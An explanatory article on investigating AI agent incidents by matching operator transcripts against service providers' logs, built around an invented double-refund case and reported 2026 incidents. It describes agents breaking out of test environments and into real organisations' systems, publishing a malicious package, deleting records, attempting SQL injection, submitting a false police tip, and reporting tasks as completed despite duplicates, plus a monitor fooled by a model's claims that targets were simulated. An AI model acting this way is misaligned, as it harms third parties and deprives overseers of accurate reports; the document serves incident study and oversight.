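# Tracing an AI agent's external effects by linking run transcripts to service logs

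## What an agent run leaves behind and who holds it

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the text the model produces causes actions such as sending a message, changing a file or moving money. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, including any sub-agents it starts. Many runs reach beyond the organisation that started them, to websites, payment systems and other companies' databases. Some have an external effect, meaning a change or disclosure that the run causes outside the organisation's own systems. Examples include a sent email and a web search that discloses a customer's name to the search engine.

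Tracing such an effect to its cause is hard mainly because no single party sees the whole path. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, keeps a transcript of what the model read, wrote and asked its tools to do. The service provider, whose website or programming interface (API) receives the agent's requests, keeps a service log of those requests and what it did with them. The model provider, whose servers run the model, is often a third party but may also be the operator. The problem became pressing in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the source of the attack became known only when the two companies' separate investigations met.

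### From a tool call to an outside service

A language model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The operator's software, usually called the harness, gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and the arguments. The harness carries out the operation, such as a database query or a request to another company's API, and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes either another tool call or a final answer. At every step, the model knows only what the harness has returned about the operation. If a request gets no reply, for example, the model reads an error message.

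Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and one request from the operator can trigger several searches before any answer comes back. Any website contacted this way receives the request from Anthropic's machines. The operator learns what ran and what it returned only afterwards, from entries in the response.

An organisation may also route its agents' traffic through a gateway, software that controls and records it. Redpanda's *How Observability Works*, which documents one such product, describes a record structured as a tree. One entry covers the whole invocation of the agent. The entries for each model call and tool execution sit beneath it, and outbound web requests sit under the tool executions that caused them. By default the agent's record includes full message content, though the operator can restrict it to metadata. A separate audit log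 records the accountable user, the affected resource and whether a policy allowed the action.

According to that documentation, the view that staff normally read leaves out the outbound web requests, which stay in the raw data. The raw data can also contain two entries for a single tool execution, one from the agent's own software and one from the gateway, so an investigator can't safely count actions by counting entries.

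The outbound request may also reach the service that acts on it indirectly, through a tool server that makes a further request. *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a blog post on tianpan.co, traces an instruction to email a quarterly report to a finance chief through a typical setup of this kind. The chat window, the agent, the tool and the email company each log the instruction under an identifier that appears in none of the other logs. The example is an illustration, and the post reports no measurements, but such a setup can easily arise because different teams built the logs and most of the logs are older than the agent.

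### The model provider's log and the service log

A model provider's log is only a partial record of what an agent did. For each model call, according to Chocron and colleagues, the provider records the input, output, time, session identifier and customer account. The provider cannot see the agent's external actions, or the tools and the machines they run on, unless the tools are its own, as with web search. It does receive the results of tool calls, because the harness sends the conversation back with each model call, but only as the harness reports them. If the harness reported a timeout, the provider's log contains a timeout, even if the external service completed the request.

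This log is also short-lived. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a similar limit for API traffic, but up to two years for content that its classifiers flag as violating its usage policy. Some customers have zero-retention agreements. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps none of these customers' prompts or responses once it has processed a request. Anthropic narrowed that option in June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it keeps prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days even for customers with zero-retention agreements, except for some eligible organisations. An investigator who starts five weeks after the event may therefore well find nothing at the model provider.

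The service provider holds the other half of the record, a log showing which of its accounts made a request, from what network address, and what changed as a result. Chocron and colleagues point out that none of this identifies the model provider, the session or the customer account behind the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) observed that the operator's logs may be more useful for understanding how a tool affects an agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's logs for understanding the tool's impacts.

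### One refund, paid twice

In an invented example, an online lamp shop runs a customer-service agent. A customer who paid $120 for order 4417 complains that the shade is scratched, and a staff member tells the agent to refund $40. The agent's refund tool sends its requests to the shop's payment company. The first call times out, so the agent tries again and the second call succeeds. The first refund had also gone through, so the customer receives $80. Because $80 is less than the price of the order, the payment company has no obvious reason to refuse the second refund.

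The shop's transcript contains these lines:

```
10:02:11  tool call          refund  order 4417  $40.00
10:02:41  tool result        error: no reply after 30 seconds
10:02:43  reasoning summary  "The refund failed. Retrying."
10:02:44  tool call          refund  order 4417  $40.00
10:02:45  tool result        success: $40.00 refunded
10:02:48  final message      "Order 4417: $40.00 refunded."
```

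And the payment company's service log contains these:

```
10:02:14  refund  payment 90315  $40.00  account lamp-shop  reason: none  completed
10:02:46  refund  payment 90315  $40.00  account lamp-shop  reason: none  completed
```

The error line is accurate, but it shows only that no reply came within 30 seconds. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) explains that after a timeout, the call may have failed before it ran, may still be running, or may have finished without the agent being able to see that it had. Anyone who reads only the transcript will nonetheless conclude that one attempt failed and one refund went out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses almost the same case, in which an agent sends a payment instruction twice, and concludes that one usually cannot tell from a transcript whether the first request reached the payment service or whether the service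 acted on it.

The service log shows that both refunds went through, but not whether the second was a mistake. A customer with two scratched shades would have produced the same two lines. The shop's agent runs and human staff all use one account, so the log can't be used to tell which run was responsible, or whether an agent was involved at all. It lists a payment number where the transcript has an order number. The log's time for the second refund is one second later than the shop's confirmation of it, so the two clocks must differ.

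In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents repeat an action that should happen only once. Nine models ran through 25,930 episodes in a sandbox of six simulated services, with faults injected at the point where a service receives a request. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When the service had done the work and only its reply went missing, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked the state of the service before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. Checking didn't help when the original request was still on its way. The check found nothing, the agent sent the request again, and both requests took effect. In this case, the same six models produced duplicates in 56% of episodes. Because Li introduced the faults, these rates don't show how often double refunds happen in ordinary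 business. The sandbox's refund tool was also safe to repeat, while a partial refund like the lamp shop's may not be. The finding about agents' final messages does carry over. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

The lamp shop's transcript is also fairly helpful because it shows the repeat. Client software often retries a failed request without involving the model, so one tool call can produce several requests. Li tested a harness that did this and found that the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A network can also deliver one request twice, in which case the transcript shows a single successful call and no error. If the agent's software crashes after the service has acted but before it has saved the reply, a transcript rebuilt after the restart may, as Jarmak notes, show an unanswered request or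 omit the call altogether.

### What an investigator has to establish

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list the information needed to investigate an agent incident. It includes the prompts, the model's reasoning and actions, timestamps and identifiers, the credentials the agent used, any errors, and the state of each tool before, during and after use. They ask developers and operators to retain most of this. When the tool is an outside service, though, the provider holds much of the information about its state. For a case like the double refund, the list reduces to six questions.

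| Question | Operator's transcript | Model provider's log | Service log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which run was it? | Yes, once the investigator has found the right transcript | Session and customer account, while the log lasts | No, only the account that made the request |
| On whose task? | Yes, if it includes who gave the instruction | Only what the prompt mentions | No |
| What did the run send? | The tool call as the model wrote it | The same | The request as it arrived |
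| Did it take effect? | Only the reply, if one came | Only the reply, as the harness passed it on | Yes |
| Whom did it affect? | The order in the task | The same | The payment, and the customer who received the money |
| What does the model's written reasoning give as the reason? | A summary, or nothing | Possibly more than the operator can read | No |

A transcript can wrongly suggest that an action failed or that it succeeded. The lamp shop's transcript contains an error for a refund that went through. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, describes the opposite case and separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In a test, the operator owns that database and can check it, but the record of the lamp shop's refund is held by the payment company.

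The request a run sends may differ from the model's tool call, because the harness builds the request from that call and may add credentials, convert an order number into a payment number, or fill in a default. An operator that records outbound traffic at a gateway may have the request itself; otherwise only the service provider has it. Ezell and colleagues want operators to record how the agent gained access to each tool, whether through the user's login, the developer's login, or an account the agent created for itself. Without that record, someone reading the account name in a service log may attribute the task to the wrong person.

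The model's reasoning is the weakest evidence. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, but operators mostly cannot read it. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that the company's API returns at best a summary, written by a different model, and that its current models return no text by default. The full reasoning comes back only as an encrypted block, which the operator can store and send back but not read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise states that reasoning tokens "are not visible via the API". Even the full text would not settle the matter, since, as Ezell and colleagues caution, what a model writes is not always faithful to the reasoning that produced its action. The lamp shop had asked for summaries, so its investigator has the four words "The refund failed. Retrying." They are consistent with the model mistaking a timeout for a failure, but they cannot show whether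 the full reasoning included the possibility that the first $40 had already gone out.

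## What developers found by searching their own transcripts

The lamp shop's investigator starts from a known effect, a customer who has $40 too much, and works back to the run that caused it. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to work in the other direction, searching a huge store of transcripts from tests and internal use to find out whether any of those runs had touched a real system. Because Anthropic was both operator and model provider, its staff could read the models' full reasoning, which the lamp shop could not do.

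### The July review

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude, the company's family of models, could have obtained internet access. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

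The six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the exercises, had noticed. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

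Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, had identified the three incidents by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, which might never have been discovered without the transcripts.

The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the transcripts had gone unread for about three months. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but in general it had put only a sample of transcripts through automated review afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A company that reviews a random tenth of its transcripts has a one-in-ten chance of picking up an incident confined to a single run, and only about a one-in-three chance of picking up any part of an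 incident spread over four runs.

### The missed batch and the wider search

Nobody can read 141,006 transcripts by hand. Each of the runs behind the incidents lasted at least ten hours, and the one that published the package took 1,881 actions. A search of this size is therefore done in stages. Someone decides which transcripts to include, a lightweight program filters them for signs of what the search is looking for, a language model reads those that pass the filter, and people check what the model flags. If one stage misses an incident, later stages can't find it, because they only receive what the previous stage let through.

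Anthropic's July review missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company explained on 9 September that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the missed set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was to investigate the incidents. The set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. This raised the count to four incidents in seven runs and moved the earliest known break-in from April back to January.

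Anthropic could make this correction only because it still had the transcripts. About seven months had passed, and model providers keep ordinary customers' logs for just 30 days.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A filter selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, for Claude to read. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

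This is good evidence against a large number of undetected break-ins, but it is weaker than you might expect from a total of 481 million transcripts, because about 472 million of them (98%) got no further than the filter. The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful but small check on the method. A search that catches only 80% of incidents would still find all four about two times in five. The four incidents were also alike, since they all came from exercises by the same partner.

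A filter that looks for web and IP addresses suits break-ins over the internet, but it would miss the lamp shop's transcript, which contains no addresses. The shop's refund tool takes an order number and an amount. When an agent acts through a tool like that, the address of the outside service is in the harness's code and need not appear in the text that the model reads or writes.

The model that reads the filtered transcripts can also be misled. Anthropic tested new monitors on the known incidents. These monitors read transcripts after the fact, including the reasoning, and look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They missed the package incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that no real harm was occurring. Separate monitors that Anthropic built to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

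When Anthropic reviewed its training environments for flaws, it found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

### The false homicide tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases that the company considers significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or obtained data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judges the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal.

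The best-known case involved a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved killing, the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that quotes the company's report at length, adds that the website contained no description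 of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

The operator's side of the record shows the task, the instructions and the gap in them, and the wording of a statement that the model plainly made up. Anthropic is less sure why the model did this. It thinks Claude was probably just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but adds that its view "may change with further analysis".

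Police records are needed to find out what happened to the tip after it arrived, because the transcript would look the same even if a detective had spent a week on it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the department did not know about the tip until Anthropic got in touch, and then found it among the website's records. The tip had been flagged as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, and had never reached homicide investigators. It was anonymous and had no contact details, and the police had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it.

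Press accounts of the delay differ, partly because they measure different things. According to the police statement that ABC News reports, the tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the department heard about it on 7 October. Discovery took 72 days and notification another nine, for a total of 81. The department complained of a "two-month delay", which is a round figure. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) also gives 7 October for the notification, but Anthropic wrote in a closing note to its report, which Bot Mutiny quotes, that it shared the finding on 8 October, once its technical review was complete. The two dates probably refer to separate steps, since TechCrunch reported a first notice on 7 October and a meeting the next day.

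Anthropic did not learn of this run from its search of 481 million transcripts, which it had described on 9 September. Either the run was not in the collection, or it was less severe than what the search was meant to find. The second possibility is more worrying, because someone looking for break-ins could read the whole transcript and correctly report none. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has also built tooling that, in tests, blocked every case in the October report.

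### The package on PyPI

The malicious package from the July review went to PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. It stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database.

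The transcript is an excellent record of the attempt, including the plan, the long effort to open an account, the upload, and the signs that outside machines were installing the package. It is a poor guide to whose machines those were, because Mythos 5 described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise. A reader who relied on its commentary would have counted no victims.

The July report gives the number of systems but doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at it. If a package sends information back, the transcript may show which machines sent it. A machine that ran the package with its outgoing connections blocked would send nothing back, so only PyPI's download records or the machine's owner could reveal it.

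In July, Anthropic identified one of the 15 systems as a security company's scanner. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. If that is right, the package may have reached no ordinary users, and the phrase "15 real systems" makes the incident sound worse than it was.

The account of the Opus 4.7 runs, by contrast, became more serious. In July Anthropic wrote that the model had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. The September assessment adds that it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletions matter a good deal to the company that owned the records, but they were missing from the July report, which appeared a week after the search began.

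### Real targets and stated beliefs

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic made its most important correction in September, when it withdrew this explanation as too strong because it had been "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Several experiments led to the change. In one, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the package run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of all actions.

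In another experiment, staff added clearer signs that the target was real and replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with the upload in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there.

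Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It did not find evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and it considers its examinations of the model's internal activity inconclusive. Either way, a model's statement that a server is simulated is not a good reason to treat it as simulated. The server's replies, which are in the same transcript, are better evidence, and a call to the server's owner is better still.

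A transcript also records only one of many possible outcomes. In July Anthropic found it encouraging that its research model had recognised a real company and stopped the attack. When staff later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic had reason to be encouraged, but the original run was a poor guide to what the model would usually do.

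Transcripts are therefore strong evidence of the task, the reasoning the model wrote down and the action it attempted, if nobody has altered them. They are much weaker evidence of whether the target was real, whether the action took effect and who was harmed. In the Philadelphia case, checking the website's records resolved questions that could not be resolved from the transcript.

### Counts from other organisations

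OpenAI's disclosures are harder to assess than Anthropic's. In September the company disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune. That figure alone doesn't show how many of its agents' logs OpenAI had searched or how many incidents it had found in them.

Counts can mislead even when the total is known. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 on its own capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, compared with about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's July review. But AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in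 which Claude could have obtained access, even if it never did. The low rate in the July review is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves once it has internet access.

A developer that searches its own transcripts also decides what to publish. During a security test in May, Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies. Google did not disclose this until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight group, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but said they showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

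Anthropic's agreement with METR is a step in that direction. It runs for eight weeks at first and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The logs of the organisations that Claude broke into belong to those organisations, so Anthropic cannot share them.

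## What outsiders found in the logs of services agents used

The outside researchers who looked into agents' activity in September 2026 had the opposite problem from Anthropic, because they had no transcripts. They worked from the public records of two websites that agents had used to reach other websites. One was urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address in its own browser and posts a report on what happened. The other was Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves a copy of a page on request.

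### The urlquery scans

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 scans that apparently came from AI agents between November 2025 and September 2026. Transluce, the AI oversight group, published the study, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, on 23 September.

A urlquery report contains the page's title, an image of the page and the web addresses that the browser contacted, as Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues explain in *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026). None of this identifies who submitted the page's address, so Cable and colleagues had to judge from the requests themselves whether an agent was responsible. They graded the evidence as higher or moderate confidence.

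They are more confident about the activity from 6 March 2026 onwards. On that day an apparent agent tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics, switching to a more elaborate approach each time one failed. From mid-April, thousands of requests used the last technique it had tried. The weaker evidence, from November 2025, consists of bursts of attempts to fetch theme-park statistics and Thai government data through a series of different addresses. A person with a short script could have made those requests, although they went to some of the same sources as the later ones.

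The requests became more elaborate between November and June, so Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this behaviour over one or more training runs. They note that the evidence doesn't prove this. The same pattern would appear if several unrelated models had used the service at different times, or if one model had received harder tasks later on. Only the developer's training records could show which explanation is right.

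Much of the activity seems to have been agents looking things up, but in three cases the agents tried to hack a site after ordinary requests had failed. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library (25–26 May), Data USA, a public statistics site (28 May), and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (20–21 June). The agents sent only a few probes each time, and Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of them worked. They could not rule out that attempts they couldn't see had succeeded, because urlquery also runs private scans and the agents could have reached the same sites by other routes.

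### Requests relayed through an intermediary

The targets' own logs would not have identified the agents either. A website's server normally records the network address of the machine that connects to it. When urlquery opens a page for an agent, the connecting machine is urlquery's, so the target's log contains urlquery's address, not the agent's. Some intermediaries add the original requester's address to the request, but they don't have to, and the target usually can't verify it.

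The evidence ends up in three places. The operator's transcript contains a request to urlquery that includes the target's address, and the target's log contains a visit from urlquery. Only urlquery could log both connections, and its public reports cover only the one to the target.

Relaying requests is not improper in itself. Anthropic's web search works the same way, and a web archive exists to fetch pages for other people. But a target that wants to complain or block the traffic will usually start with the intermediary. If the intermediary has already deleted its connection records, the target can't trace the traffic any further back, however good its own log is.

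### How the researchers attributed the activity

Cable and colleagues attributed two of the three hacking attempts, those against Data USA and the AIHW, to OpenAI's agents because the urlquery activity resembled activity on a site called DseWiki in its targets, tactics and timing. A group of agents had left messages on DseWiki between 24 May and 22 June. Other researchers had already described this group, and OpenAI had publicly confirmed that the agents were its own.

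Each of these resemblances is weak evidence on its own, because many people use Data USA and anyone can copy a tactic once someone has described it in public. The evidence is stronger when the details coincide. Majid and colleagues reproduce a wiki message from 21 June, the second day of the urlquery scans aimed at the AIHW, in which an account called ResearchHelperY asked for exact AIHW prescription data for local areas in the state of Victoria.

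The most persuasive detail is probably that requests using the technique first seen in March collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. Two unrelated operators might easily want the same statistics in the same month, but they would have little reason to stop on the same day unless an outside event stopped them both.

OpenAI later confirmed that its models had been active on the AIHW's systems. On 29 September, the company named the AIHW as one of four Australian bodies involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The researchers had therefore identified the right operator for this target without seeing any transcripts. They still could not tell which run had sent the requests, or whether it was one run or several hundred.

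They did not tie the New Mexico attempt to OpenAI, although it came only two days before the one on Data USA.

### The US and Canadian government sites

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt. In the most detailed case, agents made more than 200,000 requests on 17 June to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights statistics for schools. At least one request was a crude, unsuccessful attempt at SQL injection, which means adding database code to a query to try to make the database return more than it should.

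Here the researchers could also work out the agents' task. The agents had requested a measure of race-related bullying for four states in a particular school year. Those details match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of web research questions that Google compiled to test AI models. The question is which of South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related bullying. The agents were therefore probably taking a web research test that had nothing to do with hacking.

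The match doesn't identify the operator, because anyone can download the questions and give them to any model. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI, and nearly all of those fit the same question. The tags are a better clue, but a sender can put any text in a web address, and roughly 19 in 20 of the requests had no such tag. They are good supporting evidence, given that OpenAI's agents were active elsewhere in the same month, but would be weak evidence by themselves.

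The records are less helpful for working out what the agents were trying to do at each moment. In the 40 seconds before the injection attempt, they sent a series of odd state numbers, including 0, 99 and 999, and one blank. They may have been probing for a weakness, or trying to work out how a poorly documented database numbers its states. Cable and colleagues say the purpose is unclear without the agents' reasoning. The injection attempt is easier to interpret because it has few innocent uses.

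A spokesperson for the department said it had observed no impact on its services. Majid and colleagues independently examined the same attempt and could not verify that it had extracted any additional records.

Arquivo.pt captured 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, associated with a search for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen carried attacks, all of which apparently failed. The tactics and timing resemble those of the activity attributed to OpenAI, but the researchers do not confidently attribute these requests to the company.

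They also found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking on other US government websites, including those of the White House, the Department of Justice and several states. Some of this activity broke the sites' explicit usage policies. Across both datasets, Cable and colleagues have so far found no case of agents obtaining information that wasn't already public.

### Reports that name a model and reports that cannot

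Transluce's *Incident Investigations* summarises three further reports that volunteers wrote in October. In one, the volunteers found that MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 tried to get past website restrictions during public benchmark runs, but did not establish that any attempt succeeded. The other two reports are labelled "Model and operator unknown". One describes searches of historical newspapers through urlquery, and the other describes two attempts to answer a question about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. The question comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard test questions.

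The difference probably comes from the records kept with the runs. Whoever runs a public benchmark knows which model is taking it and normally publishes the name with the results. The Garner question also comes from a public benchmark, but recognising it identifies only the task, because many developers test their models on the same questions. An intermediary's record of one attempt can look much the same whichever model made it. To name the model, an investigator needs information from the operator, even if only a published label on a test run.

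### Records that were missing

At the end of September, Majid and colleagues at the security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating the same wave of activity using only public data. They found that agents had probed a wider set of websites, including the International Energy Agency's and the Mayo Clinic's. In some requests, agents looked for exposed files that could reveal non-public information, but the researchers found no evidence that these requests succeeded.

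Other requests from agents did reach staging environments, which are versions of a website that its owner uses to test changes before publishing them. Some of these, including the AIHW's, returned data. This is compatible with the finding by Cable and colleagues that the attempts on the AIHW had failed, because the two studies were describing different things. A staging site can answer a plain request without anyone exploiting a flaw in it. As far as Majid and colleagues know, all the data returned was already public. An owner might reasonably want to hear about both the failed attempts and the requests that returned data.

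Some of the agents' methods left records that were later erased or that the public can't read. For example, an administrator deleted the wiki page containing the message about prescription data, and the message survives because someone had kept a copy. Majid and colleagues concluded that public information alone could not rule out access to sensitive data.

The records are also not missing at random. An attempt appears in the public scans only if the agent used that service and the scan was public. If successful intrusions tended to go by another route, urlquery could show only failed attempts even though others had succeeded. A count of attempts from public scans is therefore a minimum, and the success rate calculated from them could be far from the true rate.

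### The Australian break-in

On the day Transluce published its first study, Australia's government announced that an agent had succeeded in getting into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that an internal OpenAI model had been researching public spending on medicine when it met repeated blocks and looked for ways around them. The agent had read public and non-public files and written files to the server.

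Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Readers can use it to compare the break-in with the public scans.

| | Hacking attempt in the public scans | Break-in that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| System | AIHW data pages | Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by Services Australia |
| Date | 20–21 June | 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia |
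| Result | No sign of success | Agent read non-public files and created a test file |
| Who found it | Transluce, in urlquery's public reports | OpenAI, in a review of its own runs |

Both accounts can be true because they concern different systems. Cable and colleagues added a note on publication day that the government's incident probably overlapped with theirs. The two did partly overlap, since OpenAI's agents were responsible for both and targeted the AIHW in both. According to Information Age, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the AIHW, then turned to the Medicare portal. The public scans of the AIHW date from after the break-in, so they probably record a later attempt, not the failed one that led the agent to try Medicare.

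Nobody could have inferred the break-in from those scans. Nor did the scans show that Australian government systems were safe, and Cable and colleagues did not claim that they did. OpenAI's list of affected bodies was also longer. SBS News reports that, besides Services Australia and the AIHW, it included the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, neither of which was among the three targets in the 23 September study.

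Services Australia ran the server and was best placed to record the intrusion as it happened, but it learned of the break-in from OpenAI. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability.

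It is not clear why the agency had not noticed earlier. One possible reason is that, according to OpenAI's email, the model sent its instructions through the portal's public reporting interface, without an account or password. Such requests arrive by the same route as ordinary visitors' requests, so a log can contain all of them without anyone having a reason to look.

Officials' descriptions of the damage varied. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the data consisted of aggregated statistics and that the system had not been "in any way compromised". His second claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, in which the company said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a file on the server. Albanese was more careful, saying that there was no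 evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network and that, so far, no one was believed to have accessed personal information.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticised the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure. It also states that AI developers have "the greatest visibility" of how their models behave, and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The Medicare case supports the claim about visibility when it comes to discovering an intrusion, since nobody outside OpenAI is known to have found this one first. It gives less support when it comes to establishing the consequences. OpenAI could report that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, but it was up to Services Australia and the government's investigators to check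 the server itself.

### From a log entry to a run

Service logs provide good evidence of when a request was made, what it targeted and how the service responded, but much less about the run, task, operator or intent behind it. Using Arquivo.pt's timestamps, researchers could follow the requests to the Department of Education second by second, and they could see the full web address of each one. But the 200,000 requests might have come from one run or from thousands. The researchers could identify the task because somebody had published the question, and could name a probable operator because OpenAI had already admitted to similar activity. Investigators usually won't have a published question or an admission like this to work from.

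An investigator might be able to use the "oai" tag to get from a log entry to a run. In one example that Cable and colleagues published, 17 digits follow the letters. Read as a Unix timestamp (a count of seconds that many computers use to store the time), the first ten give 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June. Arquivo.pt saved the page 17 seconds later, at 08:03:45, so the requesting software probably built the tag from its own clock.

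The tag was part of the web address, so it would normally have reached the department's server even though the agent's network address did not. If OpenAI has kept a record of the run that includes the web address, searching for the tag's 17 digits should find the run without comparing times and content. The search could fail if the agent wrote a program to generate the tags, because the transcript might then contain the program but not the individual values.

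## The Hugging Face intrusion, reconstructed from both sides

OpenAI, which ran the agents, and Hugging Face compared their records only after each had begun its own investigation, unaware that the other was investigating the same events. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test on machines it believed were isolated, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Agents found a way onto the internet, concluded that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its production systems.

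| July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Agents reach the internet and collect Hugging Face users' credentials from public pages | The earliest action it later recovers dates from 9 July |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems without OpenAI noticing | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
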